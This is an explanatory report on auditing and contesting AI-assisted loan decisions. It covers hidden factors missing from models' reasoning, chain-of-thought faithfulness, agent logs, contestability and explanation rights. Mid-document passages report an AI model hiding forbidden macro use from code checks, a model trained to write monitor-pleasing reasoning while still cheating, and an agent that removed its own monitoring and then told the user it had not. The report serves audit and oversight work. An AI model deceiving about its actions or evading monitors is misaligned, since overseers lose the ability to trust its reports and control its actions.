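The researchers flagged an attribute as a hidden factor if it had a statistically significant effect and was cited in the reasoning in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when refusing, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving. It did not cite religion in either case. Across all 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, yet Claude cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed.

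An officer reading either explanation alone would have found nothing wrong with it, because the ratio was real and relevant to lending. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the two explanations.

In the loan test, five of the seven models approved women more often, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Two models also favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. A bank that tested only for legally protected traits would have missed the effect of writing style.

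These effects are small on average, and most applicants would have received the same decision either way. But an auditor can use the same method to test a single refusal by removing one sentence from the applicant's file and running both versions several times. If the recommendation consistently changes, the explanation was incomplete in that case.

The method has weaknesses. The model that writes the two versions may change more than the intended attribute, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for reasons like this. The model that checked whether the reasoning cited an attribute agreed with human judges 84% of the time. It also counted an attribute as cited when the reasoning dismissed it. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant to lending, which removed the attribute from the list of hidden factors even if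 it had affected the decision.

Asking for reasons may also change the decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés that had no names but included clues such as hobbies and languages. The models favoured clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking for an explanation may have made the bias worse. But Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which written reasoning reduced bias in hiring. Because the evidence conflicts, the bank should test the model with exactly the instructions it will use on real applicants, including any request for reasons.

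### What an omission proves

Critics of the planted-hint test say its standard is too strict for a short written explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a language model carries out many computations at once, so any readable account must leave some out. An explanation that omits a hint may still describe part of how the model reached its answer.

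To test this, they generated up to 128 reasoning texts for each question. The chance that at least one text in 16 mentioned a professor's hint rose to about 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the two other models. For hints in metadata or formatting, extra attempts made little difference. They also took reasoning texts that omitted the hint and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the texts had affected the result even though they didn't mention the hint.

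This is a good argument against dismissing a whole text because one factor is missing. It helps an applicant much less, because an applicant receives one explanation, not 16, and may need the missing factor to win a complaint. EU law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a notice that omits the deciding factor is unlikely to provide one.

Barez and colleagues accept that some incomplete texts are useful. In a geometry problem, a model might write that one side of a triangle is 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. The written reasoning is wrong, but the answer is right and a reader can see the inconsistency. If a model uses a memorised shortcut, its text may be incomplete without being false. They consider a text actively misleading when it presents a decision process other than the one the model used. The two loan explanations may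 do this, but the geometry text does not.

The case for relying on reasoning text is stronger when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, because the text is then part of the computation. A loan decision often doesn't require written steps, so a model could settle on "refuse" early and then write reasons to match. The bank can test for this by deleting or changing a step and seeing whether the recommendation changes. But the edited text may be unlike anything the model would normally write, and the recommendation could change for that reason alone.

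Developers often skip such checks. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 21.7% treated the reasoning text as a true account of a model's computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Reasoning text may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor its chain of thought. Training can cause this kind of loss. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write harmless-looking text while still cheating. A bank should therefore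 ask its supplier whether training rewarded the model for the content of its reasoning text.

### What a model's internal activations can add

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Interpretability researchers study them to find out what information the model is using. This can reveal an influence that is missing from the model's written reasoning.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation ending in 4, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

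Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that used macros in a task where it was not supposed to, and that added an unused variable to its code stating that it had used no macros. The reasoning text did not mention this. Investigators got the lead from a tool that translates activations into words, whose output described a trick to hide the model's intent from automated code checks.

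Such a lead still needs checking, because the translation is itself a model's output. Barez and colleagues class these translation tools among the less resource-intensive methods, which give only a coarse or correlational picture. Stronger evidence comes from changing an activation and seeing whether the answer changes, but these experiments take many resources and are hard to scale to large models. The change can also have side effects. If the answer stays the same, another part of the model may have compensated for the altered part.

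For one disputed refusal, the bank will usually learn more by changing the file and running the model again than by using interpretability methods. Rerunning the model does not require access to its activations, which a bank renting a model over the internet is unlikely to have. Interpretability is more useful to the supplier, who can investigate why a sentence about religion had an effect and how to remove that effect. Neither method shows whether the bank was entitled to use a factor or what the officer did with the recommendation.

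### Checking what an agent did

An agent can also act between reading the file and reporting back. Suppose the bank lets one collect documents, query a credit register, record a decision and send the letter. The two questions of who is responsible and how the output is acted on then apply to each step. All entries in this table are illustrative.

| Question | What the auditor checks | What the auditor might find |
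|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action? | The instruction, the agent's permissions and the name of whoever granted them | The head of consumer lending allowed the agent to draft letters, but not to send them |
| Which step had the effect? | The tool call that changed something outside the agent | The refusal took effect when the agent sent the letter |
| What does the log show? | Each call, the data that came back, and the state of the bank's systems afterwards | The request to confirm the applicant's income timed out |
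| Does the agent's report match? | Each claim in the report against the log | The agent reported that it had confirmed the income |

The last row shows why the agent's own summary is a poor basis for a refusal notice. An officer who relied on it would tell the applicant that the bank had verified the income, so the applicant would have no reason to send another payslip.

Agents have already given false reports of this kind. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes an incident OpenAI discovered on 6 October. An agent that was supposed to migrate a program interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to remove the component that monitored it, then told the user that it had not done so. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", so the incident does not prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone. But a user who relied on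 the agent's report would have believed that the monitoring was still in place. Comparing the program before and after the agent's work would have shown that it was gone.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers whose agent has been stopped to keep its tool calls and application records, and to have the person responsible compare its actions with the intended work. It also warns that an action may finish before the monitoring detects a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. This is a strong reason for the bank to require an officer's approval before the agent sends a refusal. The bank should also store the log where the agent cannot edit it, because an agent that can remove a monitor may also be able to remove a log.

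### A record of reasoning as it occurred

The log shows what an agent did, but an institution usually has to give reasons too. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) argues that these reasons must come from a record of the reasoning "as it occurred", not from a summary written later. A later summary can leave out a dead end or be tailored to a complaint.

Seck's proposed system divides a decision into nine kinds of step, such as retrieving evidence, classifying a case and checking it against rules. Each step produces an output in a fixed format, which the software adds to a ledger. Every entry carries a code calculated from its contents and the entry before it, so changing an entry later breaks the chain of codes. The system sends some decisions to a person before they take effect.

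In a test on 11 appeals against refusals of medical cover, Seck's system decided 10 correctly, while two ordinary agent designs decided 6 and 5 correctly. Seck's system sent its one wrong decision to a human reviewer, but the other two designs did not flag their errors. Eleven cases are too few to show how large the advantage is, and Seck designed both the system and the test.

The ledger proves what the model wrote and when, but not that the reasons it gave produced the decision. If a language model carries out the "classify" step, its unalterable entry can still cite the debt ratio and omit the applicant's religion even if both affected the decision, just as a single long explanation can.

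Seck's argument is still right about timing, and the same rule applies to the loan officer's own written reasons. Dividing the decision into steps also helps an auditor, who can change one fact, rerun one step and see where the result changes.

Bank loan officers also rationalise their decisions, but others can question an officer and compare the answers with documents. Barez and colleagues note that people often use a model's reasoning text without any such cross-checking. They also point out that developers can inspect a model's activations in ways that nobody could lawfully or decently inspect an employee's thoughts. It is therefore reasonable to demand more evidence about a model's decisions than about an officer's.

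### Rules for relying on these explanations

The bank can write these rules into its policy and its contract with the supplier.

- Officers may use reasoning text as a list of things to check. Every fact they rely on must have a source in the file.
- If the reasoning mentions an improper factor, such as religion, the officer stops the decision and investigates, even if the text calls the factor irrelevant.
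- Nobody may cite the absence of a factor from the text as evidence that it had no effect. The auditor tests for that with paired files.
- A reason goes into a refusal notice only if the fact is correct, the bank's lending rules allow it to count, and changing it in the file changes the recommendation in repeated runs. When two facts could each cause a refusal alone, the auditor changes both together as well as separately.
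- A justification written after the decision carries its own date and the label "written afterwards". The bank never presents it as the original reasoning.
- The log and the state of the bank's systems settle what an agent did. The agent's report only helps people find the right entries.
- A faithfulness result applies to the model version, instructions, tools and types of hint in the test. The supplier repeats the test when any of these change.
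- If the bank cannot confirm the model's reasons, it uses the model only to read documents and makes the decision with a scorecard.

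## Giving the affected person grounds to contest a decision

A reason can accurately describe how the model reached its result and still give the applicant no grounds to contest the decision. Suppose the bank truthfully explains that a balance of $4,000 was too low. The applicant now knows to save more, but to challenge the refusal they have to show that the figure was wrong, that the model's inference from it was wrong, or that the bank overlooked or misused something else.

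### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes that an explanation can serve.

| Purpose | Question | What would help in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Should the bank use this score for anyone? | Error rates, overall and by group |
| Recourse | What could the applicant change to get a loan next time? | "A balance of $14,000 would have been enough" |
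| Contestability | Was this refusal wrong? | The balance the model received, set beside the applicant's own bank statement |

An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, that may justify using it, but a refused applicant still cannot tell whether they are among the other 5%. The advice about $14,000 is good recourse, but it supports a challenge only if the applicant already had that much on the day the bank decided. An applicant cannot use "You would have got the loan if you were white" to qualify next time, but it is a powerful reason to demand a new decision.

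An applicant seeking recourse takes the refusal as given, so the applicant and the bank can cooperate. Their interests conflict when the applicant challenges the refusal, because the applicant has to find an error that the bank may prefer not to disclose. For justification, the supplier and the bank must show that the model is reliable.

Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard. A bank should tell applicants which standard it applies at each stage. Otherwise, it can refuse a justified review because the applicant hasn't yet proved that the decision was wrong.

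### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, mainly use the overturn standard. They ask what evidence should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own principles, and first distinguish three decisions about the same person.

| Decision | What settles it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether the applicant really would repay | Approve if y = 1 |
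| Epistemically correct | How likely people with the applicant's true details are to repay | Approve if p(x) > τ |
| Actual | What the model estimates from the details on file | Approve if p̂(x̃) > τ |

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, x is the applicant's true details, and x̃ is the details on file. The true probability of repayment is p, the model's estimate of it is p̂, and the probability the bank requires is τ.

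Suppose the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 80% of people with the applicant's details repay. A refusal is then epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect if this applicant would repay. Both terms describe whether the decision matches the bank's own aims, not whether the bank's policy is morally right.

The definitions give four levels of error, from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest:

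1. *Normative contestability*: the decision is wrong about the person, who would in fact have repaid.
2. *Epistemic contestability*: the decision is not the one that the person's true details warrant.
3. *Somewhere contestability*: the model makes a wrong decision about some application close to the person's own.
4. *Somewhere inaccuracy*: the model's estimate is wrong for some application close by, even if all its decisions there are right.

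### Why an error nearby is not enough

Many writers expect explanations to expose mistakes by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give a vivid case from German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who wanted 1,344 Deutsche Marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case, likewise gave the size of the loan a positive weight, as if asking for more money made an applicant safer. (The researchers had let the tree grow without limit. It was right about 68% of test applicants, when approving everybody would have been right about 70%.)

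They then test three common intuitions, each with the explanation method best suited to reveal a clash.

- Very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual can reveal a break in this pattern.
- Improving a favourable input should never lower someone's chances. LIME can reveal a slope that runs the wrong way.
- Some facts are enough to settle a case. Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, finds a set of conditions under which the model's decision hardly ever changes near the person, and those conditions may contradict the intuition.

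Such intuitions can be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can sign a binding contract. Even when the intuition is right, its conflict with the model proves only that the model errs on the person's case or a similar one.

A counterfactual compares a refused application with a nearly identical one that the model would approve. If the two deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them. The comparison does not show which, so the mistake may be approving the hypothetical application rather than refusing the real one.

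Freiesleben and colleagues construct an example where this happens. Each person has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank requires 0.5. The model wrongly approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses a person at 0.20 but would approve the same person at 0.26. The bank should refuse at both values, so the counterfactual exposes a real error but doesn't help the person who asked.

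The evidence from LIME is weaker still. In the same example, the model's estimate falls from 0.5 upwards while the true chance of repaying rises. LIME accurately shows this falling slope for a person at 0.60. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, even though its estimates are wrong.

These proofs rule out a conclusive inference from a clash, but a clash can still be evidence. A mistake very close to the applicant's case is a fair reason for someone to look at the file, which is all the triggering standard requires. Freiesleben and colleagues would answer that most models err somewhere near most people, so the evidence is weak. Their result also covers only prediction errors, since they deliberately leave discrimination aside. If changing only the applicant's ethnicity turns a refusal into an approval, the applicant can object without proving anything about who would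 repay.

### A wrong input

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal. The simplest is a wrong input. Suppose the applicant in the loan example really had $14,500 in the account when the bank recorded $4,000. On the invented scorecard, which adds income to twice the balance in thousands of dollars, the true score is 50 + 29 = 79. The threshold is 78, so the applicant should have passed. (All loan figures here are illustrative.)

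An applicant who contests a refusal because the bank used the wrong balance can prove the correct one with a bank statement. The applicant must also prove that the model would have approved the application with the correct balance, so the applicant or a reviewer must be able to run the model again. This argument assumes that the model is right about people whose details are correct. The bank can hardly dispute that, because it uses the same model to refuse other applicants.

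An error does not always change the outcome. With a true balance of $13,000, the score would be 76 and the refusal would stand, though the bank should still correct its file. Applicants cannot find errors in data they never see. Freiesleben and colleagues mention errors such as duplicate credit history entries and court records that belong to someone else with the same name.

### Equally good models that disagree

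*Predictive multiplicity* means that models which are equally well supported by the evidence give different predictions for the same person. Suppose the supplier could just as well have produced this scorecard, which is equally accurate overall and has a threshold of 76:

score = 1.5 × income + 0.5 × balance

The applicant's score is now 75 + 2 = 77, and the bank approves the loan, although nothing about the applicant has changed. The loan was refused because of a choice between two models when the data did not show which was better.

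Such choices are common in machine learning. Developers choose a type of model and its settings, and software sets details such as the random starting point for training. Freiesleben and colleagues propose drawing many models at random from the same development process and counting how many would approve the person.

Suppose 30 of 100 such models approve the applicant and 70 refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. In general, the chance of a wrong decision about the person is at least the smaller of the two shares.

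The applicant has shown that the result depended partly on chance, but not that this refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, only the 30 models that approve are mistaken, and the bank's model is not one of them. The role of chance is a good reason for a person to decide the case again, but a weak reason to reverse the decision while most of the models still refuse. If 70 models approved, the bank would struggle to justify following the minority.

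The parties are likely to dispute which rival models count. An applicant's lawyer who searched long enough would probably find a model that approves the client, and the bank could search for models that refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore require a random sample of models, chosen without using the person's details. They also require the models to come from the same development process, whereas other researchers require only similar accuracy. This excludes models that don't reflect what the developers know about lending. It also gives the supplier some control over the result, because a process that leaves few choices open will produce models that rarely disagree. An auditor should check which choices the supplier allowed to vary.

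When the original scorecard and a rival model disagree about an applicant, a bank would do better to send the case to a person than to approve everyone who passes either one. For example, someone with an income of $30,000 and a balance of $25,000 passes the original scorecard with a score of 80 but fails the rival with 57.5. Approving all such applicants would loosen the bank's lending standards, and more borrowers might default.

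Producing this evidence is expensive because each rival model takes time to train and has to meet the same fairness standards as the original. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this, but reply that a right to contest is almost meaningless without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. The applicant can't pay for the search and the bank doesn't have the training data, so the supplier is best placed to do it. Because the sample of rival models does not depend on any one applicant, the supplier can build it once for each version of the model and spread the cost over every score it sells.

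### Evidence the model never saw

The third kind is *overruling evidence*, meaning facts outside the model's inputs that would change the correct decision. The applicant might have a signed contract for a $75,000 job that starts next month. The scorecard uses only current income and balance, so a refusal may be correct on those two facts even though the contract would justify approval. Freiesleben and colleagues also give the example of a student accused of cheating who can produce handwritten notes and the version history of an essay.

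Their argument rests on the principle of total evidence, that people should base beliefs on everything they know. They offer a proof that the best possible decisions using more facts are wrong no more often, on average, than the best possible decisions using fewer. This holds when the threshold is 50%. A bank that demands a 90% chance of repayment treats a default as much worse than a wrongful refusal, and extra facts could then lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid. But if the threshold reflects the bank's real costs, extra facts cannot raise the expected cost of its mistakes, so the case for considering the job contract still holds.

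The bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that it matters and a person has to judge whether it does. Applicants will send only what helps them. A reviewer can allow for this by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the new job has a trial period.

### Three ways a decision can go wrong

Huang and Grote consider the kinds of failure that a person might want to expose, and ask whether a counterfactual would help with each.

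In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) recounts that a friend told Behm he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder but had received no negative feedback about his behaviour in earlier jobs. To contest the rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on his work.

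Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two yes-or-no traits give three combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any of these counterfactuals, even if a smaller change to the application would also have reversed the decision. Otherwise a company could answer a complaint about race by pointing out that one more year of experience would have been enough.

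A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model marks as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. This makes sense in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron, so the usual link does not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see this.

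The last failure is bad data. Aisha, also invented, is refused a mortgage because the bank recorded her debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio and gave a limit that her true ratio already met. Showing Aisha her record is easier and more reliable. Both papers therefore recommend disclosing the data over giving a more sophisticated explanation for this very common kind of mistake.

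### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual chosen by the decision-maker is unlikely to be the one a person needs. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. Behm could have asked about the personality test, and Yaojun about his diet. Their proposal also makes it harder for a company to offer only the explanations that suit it.

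The limit is necessary because people can use the answers to copy the model. In the loan example, three answers are enough. The applicant's own details score 58, another $1,000 of income gives 59, and another $1,000 in the account gives 60. Anyone who guesses that the score is a weighted sum can work out the whole formula from these scores. Copying a complex model takes far more questions, but applicants can pool their answers. Answering only "approved" or "refused" slows the copying down.

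Questions can also expose private information about other people, and they help applicants game the rules. Huang and Grote note that already privileged people tend to be better able to do this, so open access could widen inequality. They suggest setting the limit on questions according to what is at stake. A bank that allows only a few questions could help applicants get more from them by not counting corrections to its own data, and by having an auditor test protected traits for every refused applicant who asks.

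A person limited to five questions may not know which five to ask. Huang and Grote compare this person to a patient who knows their own life well but not which part of it explains a headache. They take up Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers, who would know the law, the field and earlier complaints. Case workers are the expensive part of the proposal and probably the most useful, because someone who sees many refusals can recognise an error that each applicant alone would mistake for bad luck.

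### Whether people have a right to an explanation

Legislatures have created some rights to an explanation, but philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral one. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. A right to an explanation would protect *informed self-advocacy*, which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest matters most in powerful institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Vredenburgh's example of someone denied it is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without learning the charge.

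Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, instead base the right on trust. They reject the view that informed consent is a single completed transaction, especially when companies later use data for other purposes.

Vredenburgh demands a fairly modest explanation. The decision-maker describes the relevant rules in general terms and gives the reasons for them, and experts help people use this information free of charge. Reasons matter because evidence alone often means little to a non-expert. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination in the word "red" and filed a complaint, but most people with the same evidence would not have done so.

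Vredenburgh argues that general rules are often enough to correct individual mistakes, and cites Australia's Robodebt scheme. Once campaigners had publicised how the scheme averaged incomes, people could dispute their debts without details of their own case. But averaging is simple, and people knew their own earnings. A borrower whose bank has recorded the wrong balance needs to see that record as well as the general rules.

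Savulescu, Babic and Cohen want explanations to give motivating reasons, the ones that moved the decision-maker. They argue that post-hoc methods supply at most reasons that would justify the decision. Vredenburgh thinks accountability seldom requires motivating reasons. That is right when the error is an incorrect account balance, which an applicant can prove without knowing anyone's motives, but it is less convincing for discrimination, where a respectable reason such as the applicant's debts can hide the influence of their religion.

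Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises three problems for a right to explanation. First, it may be impossible to identify which factors made a difference to a complex system's decision. Second, people often want reasons, and an automated system doesn't have any. Third, the right would demand more openness from banks, hospitals and governments than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

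The first problem is serious for general claims about a model but much less so for a single case, because a bank can change one input and run the model again. The bank can also give its own reasons for counting the balance, even if the model has none. Taylor anticipates this reply and points out that companies often keep their reasons secret. But companies choose that secrecy, and a right to an explanation exists to limit it. On the cost, Vredenburgh points to existing duties to give reasons, including those in US credit law.

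Outcomes are the better test of whether a bank should use a model at all, but measuring them does little for an individual applicant. Even if an audit found that the model wrongly refuses very few people, the applicant with $14,500 would still have no loan. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) adds procedural reasons for requiring explanations and concludes that AI should not largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check its outputs. On that view, a bank may still use an opaque system in a supporting role, as long as somebody can explain the decision.

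Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to justify a right. A refused applicant could reply that nobody can tell which cases these are without examining them. But Karlan and Kugelberg have a point that other means can serve people better. Two of the kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, the data on file and the chance to submit new facts, are not explanations in the usual sense. A right to see the record and have someone reconsider it would achieve much of what people want from a right to an explanation.

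Another objection is that ordinary people could not use the explanations, because they seldom have the mix of statistical and specialist knowledge needed to interpret them. Huang and Grote attribute this objection to an earlier paper by Grote and Paulo, who would rely on independent institutions to establish that systems are safe, as happens with medicines. Yaojun's case supports their view, but Aisha's does not, since anyone can compare a figure with their own payslip. For harder cases, Vredenburgh proposes giving people access to experts free of charge.

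Paying experts is part of the "cost problem" described in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem for the right to explanation?* (Munch and Bjerring, 2025). Vredenburgh would allow AI advisers where less is at stake. A language model could reasonably suggest which entries in a file to check, because the applicant can verify each suggestion.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues, whom Huang and Grote cite, argued in 2019 that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A loan officer, for example, cannot fully report why they distrusted an applicant. If a bank may rely on that officer's judgement, it seems inconsistent to demand a full account of an AI system's score.

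The charge does not apply to Vredenburgh's argument, which covers any powerful institution that people cannot avoid. That includes institutions that use no algorithms, such as the court that condemns Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Anyone who accepts the argument should also demand reasons for human decisions, which American lenders already have to give.

Even so, a bank can sometimes owe people more evidence about a machine's decision than about an officer's, because some kinds of evidence are easier to get from a machine. The bank can enter the correct balance into the same version of the model and see the result in seconds, but it cannot restore an officer to the state of mind they were in before the complaint. Nobody demands a trace of every step in a human brain, so the double-standard argument succeeds against demanding one for a model. But it does not excuse a bank from showing people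 their data or rerunning a decision.

### What a contest-ready file contains

The affected person receives a contest-ready file, which is much shorter than the bank's full decision record. The bank can send most of the file with the refusal and the rest on request.

| Contents | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every input as the model received it, with its source and date | Spot a balance of $4,000 where a bank statement shows $14,500 |
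| The main rules in plain words, with the bank's reason for each | Argue that a rule does not fit their case |
| The score, the threshold and the share of rival models that would approve, with how the supplier chose them | Ask for a fresh decision when the models disagree |
| The kinds of relevant fact that the model ignores | Send a new job contract |
| An allowance of "what if" questions, and a way to request a test of protected traits | Check a suspicion of discrimination |
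| Anything the bank has withheld, and who can review that choice | Challenge the secrecy separately |
| A free adviser, the person who can reverse the refusal, and the deadline | Get help and send the challenge to the right place |

The file should also commit the bank to a response for each ground the applicant proves, so that the applicant does not then have to negotiate the outcome.

- If a corrected input takes the score past the threshold, the bank withdraws the refusal and treats the application like any other with that score.
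- If rival models disagree, a person who has not seen the score decides the case. If most of the models approve, the bank approves the loan unless that person records a specific reason not to.
- If the applicant sends new evidence, a reviewer considers it and explains in writing why it did or did not change the result.
- If changing a protected trait alone reverses the result, the bank withdraws the refusal, has a person decide without the score and investigates the model.

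Only a corrected input should go back through the model, because the scorecard ignores a job contract and would give the applicant 58 again.

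## Testing whether people can use what they are shown

The file an applicant uses to contest a loan decision is useful only if they can find a wrong balance in it, and the explanation on the loan officer's screen only if it improves decisions. The bank can't judge either by reading the documents itself, because the people who wrote them already know what they mean. It has to give officers and applicants realistic cases, plant errors in some, and count how many errors they find.

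### What to measure

| Measure | Whom the bank tests | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Officer | The gap between the score the officer expects from reading a file and the score the model gives |
| Agreement with correct outputs | Officer | The share of correct outputs the officer accepts |
| Error recovery | Officer | The share of wrong outputs the officer rejects and corrects |
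| Accuracy of the final decision | Officer | The share of all cases the officer decides correctly |
| Naming the inputs | Applicant | Whether the applicant can list the data the model used after reading the notice |
| Spotting an error | Applicant | The share of planted errors the applicant finds, and the share of correct files the applicant wrongly disputes |

An officer who accepts every output has 100% agreement and no error recovery, and an officer who rejects every output has the reverse. The bank therefore needs both figures. Together they determine accuracy:

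accuracy = *a* × agreement + (1 − *a*) × recovery,

where *a* is the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose the score is right about 90% of the test files, and an officer accepts 95% of the correct outputs and recovers 30% of the wrong ones. The officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. Raising error recovery to 50% increases accuracy by only 2 points, although it spares a fifth of the people the model gets wrong. An officer who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time and catch no errors at all. (These figures are illustrative.) A bank that tests only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem it most needs to find.

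### Why trust and confidence are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they trust a system or feel they understand it is much quicker than testing how they use it, but trust is an attitude and may not match how they behave when relying on the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. A trust rating also covers the system as a whole, so it cannot show whether someone accepted the right outputs or the wrong ones.

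Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that compared people's reliance on an AI's advice with whether the advice was correct. Seven reported that a change such as adding an explanation improved reliance, five that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so we can learn little from them about experienced loan officers.

Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that asked them to choose the missing panel of a pattern. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation of it. They could change their answer at each stage.

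| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer accounted for the whole gain in accuracy, and the explanation only made the students more confident. A bank that asked only how confident people felt would have judged the explanation a success. With 27 people, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy from the explanation, but it gives no reason to measure confidence instead of accuracy.

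### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how the model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

In one experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and, except for a comparison group without a model, the same predicted prices. Some people saw the model's formula, a weighted sum, while others saw a black box. The model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Because the predictions were identical, any difference in people's estimates had to come from the model's presentation.

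The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the formula with two inputs were best at guessing the prediction and said they were slightly more confident in the model. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. On average, participants with a model would have been more accurate if they had accepted its price.

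At the end of the experiment, people saw two unusual apartments, which were included to test whether they could catch a large mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not see it. A second experiment with 750 people used prices closer to the US average and had much the same results.

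Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The formula might have distracted people from the apartment itself, and guessing the model's price might have anchored them to a figure that was too high. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who saw a black box.

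In the fourth experiment, 800 people skipped the guessing stage, and half saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who didn't, as before. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that the formula had distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment.

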